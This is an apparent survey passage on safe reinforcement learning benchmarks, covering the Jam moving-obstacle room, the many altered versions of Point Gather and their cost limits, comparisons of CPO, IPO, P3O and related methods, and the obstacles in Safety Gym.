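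MPC simulates the consequences of its actions, but it still has a 35% crash rate in Maeda and colleagues' table. They write in a figure caption that it can finish a lap without accidents, which must refer to individual runs. They also point out that a planner with a short horizon may enter a state from which it cannot escape. This can happen with Circuit's own numbers. Suppose that the robot heads straight for a wall 0.285 units away at top speed. If it holds its speed for one step and brakes for the next three, it moves 0.28 units, so a four-step plan contains no collision. After the first step, though, the wall is only 0.185 units away, and the robot will move about 0.189 units towards it even if it brakes and turns as hard as it can.

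The random driver gives an earlier warning because it slows down in only one step out of five. From top speed, it will often crash within five steps if a wall is 0.4 units ahead. The threat is therefore already high at that distance, which is twice what a robot needs to stop if it brakes at once. A reference policy that rarely brakes thus makes up for a short horizon, which may be why the method avoids crashes on all three tracks with simulations of only five steps. The same caution probably helps explain its low returns on the new tracks.

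On the circular track, MPC performs better than the new method, with no crashes and more than twice the return (351 against 130), but it takes longer to compute. With 15 actions per step, there are 50,625 possible sequences of four actions, and MPC took 36.5 seconds for a 200-step episode, or about 0.18 seconds per decision. The new method needed about 0.005 seconds per decision, not counting the simulation used for the threat function. At this speed, MPC would be too slow for a robot that has to decide ten times a second but fast enough for one that decides every half second.

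## Jam: leaving a room full of moving obstacles

In Jam, a simulated robot has to leave a square room through one corner while other objects move around the room. Maeda and colleagues introduced the task alongside Circuit in 2019 and called it the most challenging task they tested. The robot steers and changes speed much as it does in Circuit, but a gap it is heading for may close before it gets there. The robot can also be hit while standing still, which cannot happen in Point Gather or Circuit.

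### The room and its rules

| Setting | Value in Jam |
|---|---|
| Room | 3 × 3 square with an exit in one corner |
| Obstacles | 8 moving discs of radius 0.1 |
| Robot | Disc of radius 0.1 |
| Obstacle speed | 0 to 0.06 per step |
| Robot speed | −0.1 to 0.1 per step |
| Obstacle steering per step | 0.15 or 0.05 radians to either side, or straight on |
| Robot steering per step | 0.30 or 0.10 radians to either side, or straight on |
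| Change of speed per step | +0.02, 0 or −0.02 for both |
| Length of an episode | 100 steps |
| Reward for approaching the exit | Set so that the total at the exit is about 85 points |
| Reward for reaching the exit | 10 points |
| Reward for stopping | −0.05 per step |
| Reward for a collision | −50 each time |

It is unclear whether the total of 85 points includes the 10 for reaching the exit.

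The robot is faster than the obstacles and can turn twice as sharply, so it should be able to escape any one of them. The difficulty is avoiding all eight at once. A collision happens when the centres of the robot and an obstacle come within 0.2 of each other, so together the obstacles can block the robot's centre from about 11% of the floor at any moment.

The obstacles move at random, but their direction changes gradually. If an obstacle picks each of its 15 combinations of steering and speed change equally often, its heading typically changes by only about 13 degrees over five steps. Its current position and velocity can then be used to predict its position well over the next few steps but poorly fifty steps ahead. Jam therefore tests whether a robot can anticipate movement, mostly a few steps ahead. The obstacles do not chase the robot or make way for it, as a person or another driver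 might.

### Corners where obstacles vanish

The three corners without an exit each have a safety zone of radius 0.5, and any obstacle that enters one disappears. Maeda and colleagues added the zones because the task seemed too hard without them, since the robot could not avoid a collision in some situations. They hoped the zones would give an optimal policy a reasonable chance of success, but they do not report that chance. When some collisions are unavoidable, the lowest achievable crash rate is above zero, and readers who don't know it cannot tell how much of a measured crash rate a better policy could prevent.

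Another way to keep a task solvable is to slow the obstacles down. *Dynamic Interval Restrictions on Action Spaces in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a test with four obstacles that each move between two fixed points, slowly enough that the agent can always escape. Jam's obstacles can reach 60% of the robot's top speed, and several may converge on the robot at once.

The zones may also make waiting a good strategy. This is an inference from the geometry, since Maeda and colleagues do not say whether any of their robots waited. If an obstacle disappears once its centre is within 0.5 of a corner, it cannot reach a robot whose centre is within 0.3 of that corner, because the two centres are always at least 0.2 apart. The robot is small enough to fit there.

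Waiting also loses the robot few points. Even from the corner opposite the exit, it can get out in a little over 40 steps at top speed, so it could wait for about 55 steps and still leave in time. Standing still for that long would lose it less than 3 points, compared with 50 for a collision. While it waits, some obstacles would probably drift into a safety zone and disappear, and the rules do not mention replacements.

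A trained robot might not do this, because it must first reach a safety zone and because discounting later rewards favors leaving sooner. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, a delay of 55 steps cuts the value of all rewards that follow by about 42%. The robot's behavior also depends on how it is rewarded for approaching the exit. The estimate above assumes that it is rewarded for progress, so it can collect the same amount later.

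### Adding up the danger from each obstacle

Maeda and colleagues allow only actions with a low threat, which is the estimated probability that a random driver would crash in the next five steps. A network would need training data on every combination of eight obstacles' positions and velocities to learn this probability directly for a whole room. They instead trained a network on a world with a single moving obstacle, in addition to the fixed-point network they used for walls. The moving-obstacle network is larger, with three hidden layers of 500 units each, compared with layers of 100 and 50 units in the fixed-point network.

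In the full room, the algorithm calculates the threat from each obstacle separately and adds the results. Theorem 3 in the 2019 paper justifies this:

**threat from all N obstacles ≤ threat from obstacle 1 + … + threat from obstacle N**

The inequality comes from Boole's inequality: the chance that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances. If an action carries a threat of 0.02 from each of eight obstacles, the bound on the total is 8 × 0.02 = 0.16. If the eight possible collisions were independent, the exact probability would be 1 − 0.98⁸, or about 0.149, so the bound would be only slightly too high.

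In robotics, *Fast Certification of Collision Probability Bounds with Uncertain Convex Obstacles* (2020) applies the same sum to robots with several moving parts, and *FPR* (2018) notes that the bound is tight when the total risk is small. When the risk is large, the sum becomes useless as a probability. Eight threats of 0.2 add up to 1.6, while the exact figure for independent collisions is 0.83. The sum is also too high when collisions tend to happen together. If two obstacles travel side by side and the robot would hit both in the same 2% of runs, the sum is 4%, but the probability of a collision is 2%.

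Boole's inequality holds whether or not the events are independent. Theorem 3 still needs two assumptions, because the algorithm learns each threat in a world with only one obstacle, and what it learns must remain correct in a room with many.

The first assumption is that the reference policy ignores the obstacles and acts only on the robot's own state. A policy that reacted to obstacles might swerve away from obstacle A and into obstacle B, a crash that would never occur if B were the only obstacle. The random driver satisfies this assumption, and the DQN that later drives the robot doesn't have to, because the threats describe what would happen if the random driver took over.

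The second assumption in the proof is that, given the state of the robot, the obstacles move independently of one another, so an obstacle may react to the robot but not to another obstacle. Jam's random movers satisfy this assumption as long as they pass through each other. The assumption fails for a driver on a busy motorway, an application Maeda and colleagues also mention, because cars brake for the cars in front of them. Threats learned with one car at a time could then be too low.

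Because the algorithm looks only five steps ahead, distant obstacles add nothing to the sum. In five steps, the robot can move at most 0.5 units and an obstacle 0.3, so they cannot collide if their centres are more than 1.0 apart. For a robot in the middle of the room, about three of eight evenly spread obstacles would be close enough to contribute. Adding obstacles still raises the sum, so a fixed threshold leaves the robot fewer actions to choose from.

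A designer could instead limit the risk from each obstacle separately. *DiffCVaR* (2026) sets an allowed probability of violating a safety condition for each obstacle, and represents each obstacle's future movement as a mixture of several possible paths. Separate limits do not tighten as the room fills up, but the total risk can grow. In the example above, all eight threats would pass a limit of 0.02 per obstacle, but a limit of 0.1 on their sum would block the action.

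### Results with 3, 8 and 15 obstacles

Maeda and colleagues trained each learned policy with eight obstacles and then tested it with three, eight and 15. The threat networks don't need retraining, since adding or removing obstacles only changes the number of terms in the sum. The table gives the return, with the crash rate in brackets. The number after "DQN" is the weight of the collision penalty used in training.

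| | Threat function + DQN | 2-step MPC | 3-step MPC | DQN, 5 | DQN, 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 obstacles | 78.2 (0%) | 47.45 (33%) | 77.5 (5%) | 77.2 (4%) | 4.4 (17%) |
| 8 obstacles | 69.1 (0%) | 21.32 (59%) | 65.3 (20%) | 47.1 (38%) | −1.0 (24%) |
| 15 obstacles | 33.0 (2%) | −2.5 (80%) | 36.6 (45%) | 16.5 (66%) | −16.8 (51%) |
| Computing time per episode | 1.2 s | 2.8 s | 285 s | 0.4 s | 0.4 s |

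With three obstacles, the better methods perform similarly. The new method, 3-step MPC and the DQN with the small penalty score within one point of each other, and none crashes in more than 5% of episodes. With eight obstacles, the new method has the highest return and no crashes, while the same DQN crashes in 38% of episodes. This is stronger evidence for the threat function than the results on Circuit's new tracks, because this DQN had trained with eight obstacles, whereas the ordinary DQNs in Circuit had never learned to handle different walls. However, the new method started with its simulated practice at avoiding obstacles.

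Judging by its returns, the DQN with the large penalty barely leaves its starting area. If each crashed episode contains one collision, it earned only about 13 points before penalties with three obstacles, and fewer with more obstacles. Yet it crashed in 17% of the three-obstacle episodes, about four times as often as the DQN with the small penalty, probably because it stayed in the room for all 100 steps and gave the obstacles more time to run into it. In Point Gather, a heavy penalty can keep the robot safe by making it stand still, but in Jam a robot that stands still can be hit unless it waits in a safe place.

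MPC has a different problem: its computing time rises steeply as it plans further ahead. Going from two steps to three multiplies the number of possible action sequences by 15, from 225 to 3,375, but it multiplied the computing time by about 100. The planner also has to account for where the obstacles might go, and Maeda and colleagues note that these possibilities grow exponentially with both the length of the plan and the number of randomly moving objects. The 3-step planner takes 285 seconds for 100 steps, or almost three seconds per decision. The new method takes 0.012 seconds per decision, not counting the simulations that trained its threat networks.

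With 15 obstacles, the new method has a low crash rate but makes little progress towards the exit. Its return of 33.0 is far below the roughly 85 points for reaching the exit, and collisions explain almost none of the gap. Stopping can reduce the return by at most 5 points over a whole episode. If robots that fail to leave finish no farther from the exit than they started, an average this low means that the robot got out in fewer than half of the episodes. This conflicts with Maeda and colleagues' statement that the robot can leave the room consistently even when the number of obstacles changes. Even with eight obstacles, the return of 69.1 suggests that some episodes ran out of time.

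A separate count of timeouts would show whether a method with few collisions also reaches the goal. *DUGM-R* (2026), which tests robot navigation among moving obstacles, reports successes, collisions and timeouts separately. Among the planners it compares, Nav2 MPPI had the lowest collision rate, at about 3%, but it timed out in 61.1% of episodes and succeeded in only 35.6%.

### What a collision has to cost

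With 15 obstacles, 3-step MPC has a higher return than the new method, but it crashes in 45% of episodes, compared with 2% for the new method. This ranking depends on the penalty of 50 points per collision, which Maeda and colleagues chose.

To see how much, assume that a crashed episode contains exactly one collision. The new method then lost 0.02 × 50 = 1 point per episode to collisions, so it earned 34.0 points before penalties. MPC lost 0.45 × 50 = 22.5 points and earned 59.1. If a collision costs p points, the returns are:

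**new method: 34.0 − 0.02p  MPC: 59.1 − 0.45p**

The two methods are equal when the penalty p is 25.1 / 0.43, or about 58 points. Above that, the new method ranks higher. If crashed episodes contained two collisions on average, the ranking would reverse at about 54 points.

In Jam, the new method overtakes MPC once the penalty rises by about a sixth, whereas on Circuit's narrower track the penalty had to rise more than sixfold. This calculation keeps both policies fixed and changes only the penalty used to score the episodes. A planner that knew about the higher penalty might choose different actions.

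The difference in return may also be due to chance. MPC loses 50 points to a collision in 45% of its episodes, so the penalties alone have a standard deviation of about 25 points. Over 100 test episodes, the standard error of the average would be about 2.5 points, and the methods differ by only 3.6 points. The gap in crash rates, 43 percentage points, is far too large to be due to chance in a test of that size. This row therefore supports a firm conclusion for readers who consider a collision much worse than failing to leave the room, but the returns are nearly tied.

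### Gaps that hinder a repeat

As with Circuit, Maeda and colleagues do not report how many test episodes the table is based on. They also give no error bars and do not say how many training runs produced the policies they tested.

The main text and the appendix also disagree about where the exit is, with the main text putting it in the top right corner and the appendix in the top left. This does not matter if the robot's starting position and the safety zones are mirrored along with the exit, because mirroring the whole room would not change its difficulty. But the written description does not give a starting position, and the robot's distance from the exit strongly affects how many obstacles it meets.

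The penalty weights are a more serious problem. The appendix first lists 5, 50 and 500 for Jam, but then describes training that started with a weight of 5 and gradually increased it to final values of 1, 10 and 50, so that the robot would learn to reach the exit before learning to avoid collisions. A weight cannot increase from 5 to 1, and 1, 10 and 50 are also the weights listed for Point Gather, so the second set is probably a copying error. The results table includes only 5 and 500. It omits 50, which might have been the best of the three. As in Circuit, this baseline is not a true Lagrangian method.

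The appendix lists planning horizons of three, four and five steps for MPC, but the table includes a two-step version. Maeda and colleagues do explain why the table leaves out longer horizons, saying that searching more than three steps ahead would have taken too long.

CPO appears in the learning curves but not in the table, so there are no results for it with three or 15 obstacles. Its results in the learning curves are also hard to interpret. Maeda and colleagues define Jam with 15 separate actions, but their CPO policy samples continuous actions from a normal distribution, and they do not explain how they converted one into the other. If CPO could steer by any amount, it was solving a slightly different control problem from the DQN.

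The 2021 version of the paper, by Maeda and colleagues, still includes a navigation task with moving obstacles. But for a new comparison, rerunning every method in one implementation of the room would be safer than copying numbers from the 2019 table.

### When a collision ends the episode

A robot in Jam is penalized for each collision, which implies that it can continue afterwards. Dynamic Obstacles, a similar task in MiniGrid, ends the episode at the first collision. MiniGrid is a library of simple worlds made of square tiles. Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai and colleagues (2023) write in *Minigrid & Miniworld* that it began as a tool for graduate students at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, and that they kept it simple so that users could easily change it.

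According to the Farama Foundation's *Dynamic Obstacles* page, the agent must cross an empty room to a green square without touching any of the moving obstacles. It can turn left, turn right or move forward, and it sees only part of its surroundings. The standard rooms range from 5 × 5 to 16 × 16 tiles. An episode can end in three ways:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Agent reaches the green square | 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / maximum steps) |
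| Time runs out | 0 |
| Agent hits an obstacle | −1 |

A crash is always the worst outcome here, since even the slowest success earns 0.1. In Jam, by contrast, a robot that hits one obstacle and still reaches the exit earns about 85 − 50 = 35 points, more than a robot that waits safely in a corner until time runs out.

In MiniGrid, crossing the room can still be worth a considerable risk of crashing. An agent that succeeds in half the allowed time earns 0.55, while a crash gives −1 and a timeout gives 0. Trying to cross therefore has a higher expected return than timing out as long as the chance of a crash is below 0.55 / 1.55, or about 35%. Since a high return doesn't prove that an agent is safe in this task either, papers that use it need to report the crash rate separately.

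Ending the episode also changes what the agent learns. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (2021) argues for stopping at the first violation because an ideal policy never breaks the constraint, so the agent need not learn what to do afterwards. Stopping also avoids using training time on runs that have already gone wrong. The first argument is weaker when the cost limit allows occasional accidents, as in Point Gather, because even the best policy may then have to continue after one. A robot trained this way gets no practice at recovering from a collision, which matters in a crowded room like Jam's, where the next obstacle may be only a few steps away.

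Results for tasks with the same name can also differ because the agent sees more or less of its surroundings. *RIDE* (2020) describes Dynamic Obstacles with the same penalty and ending but a 3 × 3 view, whereas the Farama Foundation lists a 7 × 7 view. An agent with the smaller view has less warning of an approaching obstacle, so the two crash rates are not directly comparable.

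## Point Gather in later papers: one name, several tests

Later papers kept the name Point Gather but often changed the task. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2019) raised the cost limit and subtracted 10 points from the reward for each bomb collected. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) also subtracted points for bombs, and used more apples and longer episodes. The table compares these versions and three others with the original, which Achiam and colleagues used to test CPO.

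| Version | Apples | Bombs | Steps per episode | Points per apple | Points per bomb | Cost limit | Safety measure | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achiam and colleagues (2017) | 2 | 8 | 15 | 10 | 0 | 0.1 | Bombs per episode, discounted | 5 |
| Chow and colleagues (2019) | 2 | 8 | 15 | 10 | −10 | 4 or 2 | Bombs per episode | 10 |
| Maeda and colleagues (2019) | 2 | 10 | Not given | 10 | Unclear | Not given | Crash rate | 10 |
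| Liu and colleagues (2019) | 2 | 8 | Not given | Not given | None stated | 0.1 or 1 per episode; 0.005 per step | Bombs per episode, discounted; bombs per step | 10 |
| *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions* (2020) | 2 | 8 | 15 | 10 | 0 | 4 | Bombs per episode | 10 |
| Zhang and colleagues (2022) | 8 | 8 | 100 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | Bombs per episode | 5 |

Maeda and colleagues write that they used exactly the original setting, but they list 10 bombs instead of 8. The number may be a mistake, or their task may have been harder than the original. Their description of the reward breaks off mid-sentence after the 10 points for an apple, so it is unclear whether a bomb also lowered the reward.

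Chow and colleagues set the cost limit at 4 for methods built on deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which reuses data from earlier policies, and at 2 for methods built on proximal policy optimization (PPO), which learns only from the current policy's episodes. They explain that the PPO versions control the cost better and can meet lower limits.

Liu and colleagues set a limit of 0.005 bombs per step, while the original limit is 0.1 bombs per episode. If their episodes last 15 steps, as in the original, their limit allows 0.005 × 15 = 0.075 bombs per episode, which is only a little stricter. With 100-step episodes, it would allow 0.5.

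The same paper also includes versions with two kinds of bombs and a separate limit for each. One had three bombs of the first kind with a limit of 0.04 and five of the second with a limit of 0.06, so the limits again added up to 0.1. Another test added random noise to the robot's movements.

### A bomb in one episode out of four

Suppose that a robot hits one bomb in one episode out of four and none in the other three. The same behaviour passes some of these tests and fails others:

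| Test | Measured value | Limit | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, and main test in Liu and colleagues | 0.25 per episode, or slightly less after discounting | 0.1 | No |
| Per-step test in Liu and colleagues, assuming 15 steps | 0.017 per step | 0.005 | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.25 per episode | 0.5 | Yes |
| Looser test in Liu and colleagues | 0.25 per episode, or slightly less after discounting | 1 | Yes |
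| Chow and colleagues, PPO | 0.25 per episode | 2 | Yes |
| Chow and colleagues, DDPG, and the 2020 paper on backward value functions | 0.25 per episode | 4 | Yes |
| Maeda and colleagues | Crash rate of 0.25 | Not given | Unknown |

When Liu and colleagues loosened the limit to 1, their method, interior-point policy optimization (IPO), produced a policy that hit about 0.25 bombs per episode. That is two and a half times the original limit of 0.1, but only a sixteenth of a limit of 4. The same policy would have counted as unsafe in their main experiment, which used the limit of 0.1.

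### Limits that an untrained robot can meet

Before any training, the robot in Liu and colleagues' paper moved at random and hit about 0.8 bombs per episode. It already met a limit of 1, but to meet a limit of 0.1 it had to learn to avoid most of the bombs it had been hitting. A limit of 4 is five times the untrained rate. To exceed it, a robot has to hit more than half of the eight bombs, on average, in only 15 steps.

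*Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions* uses this limit. Its method estimates the cost the robot has incurred before reaching its current state, adds the expected future cost, and tries to keep the total within the limit in every state. In three simulated robot tasks, the method stayed within the limits during most of training, and did so more reliably than Chow and colleagues' method. But on Point Gather, staying below 4 is weak evidence of safety if an untrained robot can do it too.

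Even so, Chow and colleagues report that some of their trained agents broke their limits. The Lagrangian version of PPO exceeded the limit on Point Gather during training, so it averaged more than 2 bombs at some point. It is hard to see how a robot could do so much worse than one that moves at random, unless the two groups used different robots or counted bombs differently. Both groups name the 2017 paper as the source of the task, and neither describes a difference that would explain the result.

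The limit also affects how much freedom the Lyapunov method has. A Lyapunov function is a tool that control engineers use to prove that a system stays stable, and Chow and colleagues use one to turn a limit on a whole episode into a limit on each action. They start from a policy that meets the limit d. In the simplest version of the method, a new action may raise the expected future cost, compared with what the current policy would do, by at most

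**(1 − γ) · (d − cost of the current policy)**

The method thus spreads the unused part of the limit over the coming steps. With γ = 0.99, a limit of 4 and a current cost of 1, each action may add 0.03 to the expected cost. With a limit of 0.1 and a current cost of 0.05, it may add only 0.0005. An estimation error of 0.01 would be minor in the first case and twenty times the allowance in the second. Good results at a limit of 4 therefore do not show that the method would work at 0.1.

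### When a bomb also costs points

In the original task, a robot that drives through a bomb to reach an apple earns 10 points and adds 1 to the cost. Without a limit on the cost, the robot would gain from doing this, and the task tests this conflict between reward and safety. Chow and colleagues' version gives 10 points for the apple and takes away 10 for the bomb, while Zhang and colleagues' version gives 1 and takes away 1. In both versions, driving through a bomb to reach an apple earns nothing overall, so even an algorithm that ignores the cost has a reason to avoid bombs.

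The effect is easy to see in the objective of a Lagrangian method. If the reward already contains a penalty of w points per bomb, the method maximises

**points for apples − (w + λ) · bombs**

where λ is the multiplier that it adjusts. The built-in penalty does part of the multiplier's work. Suppose that a robot in the original task needs a total penalty of 8 points per bomb to stay within the limit. With w = 10, it stays within the limit even if λ is zero, and an ordinary algorithm with no safety mechanism would pass the test.

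With the rewards that Chow and colleagues list, the policy with the highest reward already meets both limits, 2 and 4. Two apples bring at most 20 points, so a robot that hits more than 2 bombs on average has a negative return and would do better to stand still (leaving aside discounting, which matters little over 15 steps). The test can still show whether an algorithm stays within the limit while it learns, but not how well it trades reward for safety after training.

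Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the punishment in the reward keeps the robot away from bombs "to some extent", even when they train it with plain PPO, which ignores the cost. They also note that plain PPO still exceeds their limit of 0.5, so the conflict is weaker than in the original but has not disappeared. One likely reason it remains is that their episodes contain eight apples, and a shortcut through a bomb can save enough time to reach two more, which is worth the lost point.

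Subtracting bombs from the reward also means that the reported return is no longer a measure of how many apples the robot collects. Adding the average number of bombs back gives an estimate of the apples, provided that the reported returns and costs are undiscounted:

| Method | Return | Bombs per episode (limit 0.5) | Estimated apples per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | 4.57 ± 0.54 | 0.51 ± 0.10 | 5.08 |
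| PPO with a Lagrangian | 3.49 ± 0.33 | 0.48 ± 0.09 | 3.97 |
| FOCOPS | 3.14 ± 0.79 | 0.51 ± 0.14 | 3.65 |
| CPO | 3.11 ± 0.29 | 0.73 ± 0.17 | 3.84 |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. P3O, the new method from Zhang and colleagues, penalizes only the part of the cost above the limit. They prove that a large enough fixed penalty gives the same solution as the constrained problem. FOCOPS, a 2020 algorithm, replaces CPO's computationally demanding update with a simpler one.

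P3O's return is 47% higher than CPO's, but it collects only about 32% more apples. The rest of the gap comes from CPO's extra bombs, which lower its return and also raise its cost. Judged by return, CPO comes last, while by apples it is slightly ahead of FOCOPS. (The text of the paper puts P3O's advantage over CPO at 34%, apparently because it divides the difference by P3O's own return.)

### Crash rates instead of averages

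Maeda and colleagues tested their threat-function method on Point Gather, Circuit and Jam. In Point Gather, as in Jam, they added up the estimated danger from each obstacle. A DQN with a collision penalty earned more reward than their method but had a crash rate of about 0.8.

A robot that crashes in 80% of episodes hits at least 0.8 bombs per episode on average, eight times the original limit. It could still meet a limit of 4 if it hit no more than five bombs in the average crashed episode. So a policy that one paper presents as very dangerous could count as safe in two others.

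They tried penalties of 1, 10 and 50 for this DQN but do not say which one led to the crash rate of 0.8. If these are points per bomb, it was probably not 50. At that crash rate, the robot would lose at least 40 points per episode to bombs and could earn at most 20 from apples, so a well-trained DQN would stand still instead. With a penalty of 1, the robot would lose only a tenth as many points from a bomb as it gains from an apple, so a high crash rate would be unsurprising. The result would then show only that the penalty was too small, not whether a DQN can learn to avoid bombs.

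The algorithms also differed in how finely they could control direction and speed. A DQN needs a finite list of actions, so Maeda and colleagues gave it nine values for each control, or 81 combinations. CPO could use any value in between. Finer control should make it easier to pass close to a bomb without touching it, so it may explain some of the difference between the DQN's and CPO's results. Maeda and colleagues plot a curve for CPO but discuss only the DQN's result on this task, and without knowing the cost limit, readers can't tell from the curve whether CPO stayed within it.

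### What the papers found about CPO

In the 2017 experiment, CPO held the average cost almost exactly at 0.1. Later papers are more critical of CPO, but two of them provide little evidence about the original algorithm. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions* objects to the computation CPO needs for each update, but its experiments include only a Lyapunov method and an algorithm without constraints.

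Chow and colleagues compared their method with a PPO-based variant of CPO. They found that correcting individual actions often led to faster learning and fewer violations than restricting changes to the policy's parameters, as CPO does. For practical reasons, including the computation required, their variant omits the backtracking line search, one of CPO's safeguards. A violation by the variant is therefore weak evidence against the complete algorithm.

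Liu and colleagues come much closer to repeating the original test, using the same apples and bombs and a limit of 0.1. CPO learned faster than IPO at first, but IPO ended with a higher reward and a lower cost. They say CPO stops improving once it satisfies the limit. At the looser limit of 1, both methods earned almost as much reward as algorithms that ignore the cost. CPO averaged about 1 bomb per episode, more than the untrained robot, while IPO averaged about 0.25.

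The two methods treat unused allowance differently. If the limit does not restrict CPO's next step, its multiplier is zero, and it has no reason to prefer a route with fewer bombs. IPO instead adds a "barrier" to the objective:

**log(limit − cost) / t**

This term falls towards minus infinity as the cost approaches the limit. Liu and colleagues show that it acts like a multiplier of 1 / (t · margin), where the margin is the limit minus the cost. They usually set t to the highest possible return, which would be 20 with the original rewards:

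| Limit | Cost | Margin | Equivalent multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 50 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.07 |

The multiplier never reaches zero, so IPO always penalizes hitting another bomb. When two routes earn the same reward, even a multiplier of 0.07 leads the agent to take the safer one.

Whether this makes IPO better depends on how cost is judged. Liu and colleagues count a lower cost as better even below the limit, so CPO's 1 bomb per episode is a poor result by their standard. Achiam treats a cost closer to the limit as better, which makes the same result perfect. By the definition of a CMDP, both policies are safe, and they are equally good because they earn about the same reward. Most people would still prefer the robot that hits fewer bombs. IPO's higher reward at the limit of 0.1 does conflict with the 2017 view of CPO, because a different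 standard for cost cannot explain it.

Part of the IPO experiment is hard to reproduce from the description. The barrier takes the logarithm of the limit minus the cost, so it is defined only when the cost is below the limit. The untrained robot hits about 0.8 bombs per episode, so at a limit of 0.1 IPO would have to start with log(−0.7). The published pseudocode has no step for bringing the cost down first. Zhang and colleagues raise the same objection to IPO in general, and their penalty works from any starting policy.

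Liu and colleagues also left CPO out of their test with a per-step limit because CPO does not support such limits. But if all Point Gather episodes last 15 steps, a limit of 0.005 per step is the same as 0.075 per episode, so CPO could still have run with that per-episode limit and almost no discounting.

In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, CPO averaged 0.73 bombs per episode, above the limit of 0.5. The whole confidence interval lies above the limit, so the violation is unlikely to be due to chance. They suggest that CPO's linear approximations of reward and cost may be the cause.

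Another possible explanation is the amount of data per update. Achiam and colleagues gave CPO 50,000 steps per update, or about 3,300 episodes. Zhang and colleagues list a buffer of 3,000 steps, which holds 30 episodes of 100 steps. If the number of bombs collected per episode roughly follows a Poisson distribution, the standard error of the average cost is √(0.5 / 30), or about 0.13. That is about a quarter of the cost limit, compared with about a twentieth in Achiam and colleagues' setup. CPO recalculates its multiplier from each batch, so an inaccurate cost estimate immediately affects the policy update.

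Noise in the measured cost would push CPO below the limit as often as above it, so noise alone does not explain an average of 0.73. But a small batch also gives a poor estimate of which policy changes raise the cost, so CPO may take steps that are more dangerous than predicted. Running CPO on this version with batches of 3,300 episodes would show how much of the violation comes from the data and how much from the algorithm.

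*ACPO* (Agnihotri, Jain and Luo, 2024) measures reward and cost as long-run averages per step. Its algorithm, which is related to CPO but designed for such averages, also appears in the 2025 thesis *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*. On Point Gather, CPO and ACPO performed similarly at first, but ACPO ended with 52.5% more average reward than CPO, without more constraint violations.

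They trained CPO to maximise a discounted return, with a discount factor of 0.999, and then scored it on the undiscounted average. The effect of this mismatch depends on episode length. In the original 15-step episodes, the last reward would keep 98.6% of its value, so the mismatch could hardly produce a gap of 52.5%. Over 1,000 steps, the length of their evaluation runs, the last reward keeps only 37% of its value, and CPO could learn to neglect what happens late in a run.

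Agnihotri and colleagues also set the maximum policy change δ to 0.0001, a hundredth of the value that Achiam and colleagues used for CPO. The distance a policy can move in one update grows with the square root of δ, so each update can move it only a tenth as far. If Agnihotri and colleagues used this value for CPO too, CPO may have needed more updates to reach its best policy.

Their safety figures come from a different stage of learning than the 2017 figures. After every 1,000 training steps, they tested the current policy in ten separate runs with its random exploration switched off, so the cost curve excludes bombs the robot hit while exploring.

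## Safety Gym: a common test with some moving obstacles

By 2019, researchers were testing safe exploration in different environments and measuring safety in different ways, as the many versions of Point Gather show. Ray and colleagues gave this as their reason for building Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in November 2019. They noted that an earlier collection, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), had only one environment for measuring safe exploration.

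Safety Gym consists of a suite of 27 ready-made environments and a tool for building more. Eighteen contain things the robot must avoid. The other nine contain none, so researchers can check that an algorithm can learn the task before they add the safety requirement.

### Three robots and three tasks

Each environment combines one of three robots, one of three tasks and one of three levels of difficulty. The simplest robot, Point, moves on a flat surface and has one control for turning and one for driving forwards or backwards. Car has two wheels with separate motors and must coordinate them even to drive straight. Doggo has four legs with three controls each, so it has to learn how to walk as well as where to go. Its designers made it stable enough to stay upright and move a little even when its actions are random.

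In the Goal task, the robot drives to a marked circle. In Button, it presses whichever of several buttons is lit, and in Push, it pushes a box into a marked circle. After each success the simulator sets a new target and the episode continues, so the return depends on how many targets the robot reaches in 1,000 steps.

The robot also earns reward for moving closer to the target. Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* page gives the formula as the reduction in distance to the target, multiplied by a constant. With the default settings in *engine.py*, the main file of the Safety Gym code, moving 2 units closer earns 2 points and reaching the target earns 1 more. Moving 2 units away loses 2 points, so a robot cannot collect points by driving back and forth.

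Level 0 has nothing to avoid, level 1 has some unsafe objects, and level 2 has many. The simulator draws a new random layout for each episode, so the robot cannot memorise a safe route. This is also true of Point Gather, but not of Circuit. The simulator discards layouts in which objects are too close together and checks that the robot does not start in an unsafe position.

### Five things to avoid

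| Object | Behaviour | What adds to the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Circle on the floor that the robot can drive through | Being inside it |
| Vase | Light block that moves when the robot pushes it | Touching or moving it |
| Pillar | Solid obstacle that never moves | Touching it |
| Button | Small object that never moves | Pressing one that is not the current target |
| Gremlin | Block that travels in a circle | Touching it |

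The cost is 1 for every step on which the robot does something unsafe and 0 otherwise. A robot that takes 12 steps to cross a hazard has a total cost of 12, whereas a bomb in Point Gather adds 1 only once. Touching two objects on the same step still adds only 1. By default, a vase also adds to the cost for as long as it is moving, so a single bump can add several points.

The cost counts unsafe steps rather than collisions, so an episode with a cost of 25 may contain one slow drive through a hazard or 25 brief touches.

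### Gremlins in 6 of 18 environments

The paper does not list the number of objects in each environment, but the documentation of Safety-Gymnasium, the 2023 successor, gives most of them:

| Task | Level 1 | Level 2 | Moving obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 8 hazards, 1 vase that costs nothing to hit | 10 hazards, 10 vases | No |
| Button | 4 hazards, 4 gremlins, 4 buttons | More hazards and gremlins | Yes |
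| Push | 2 hazards, 1 pillar that costs nothing to hit | 4 hazards, 4 pillars | No |

Gremlins appear only in the Button task, which accounts for 6 of the 18 constrained environments (three robots at two levels each). In SG6, the set of six environments that Ray and colleagues recommend to researchers with limited computing power, only PointButton1 has gremlins. The other five are PointGoal1, PointGoal2, PointPush1, CarGoal1 and DoggoGoal1 (each name gives the robot, task and level).

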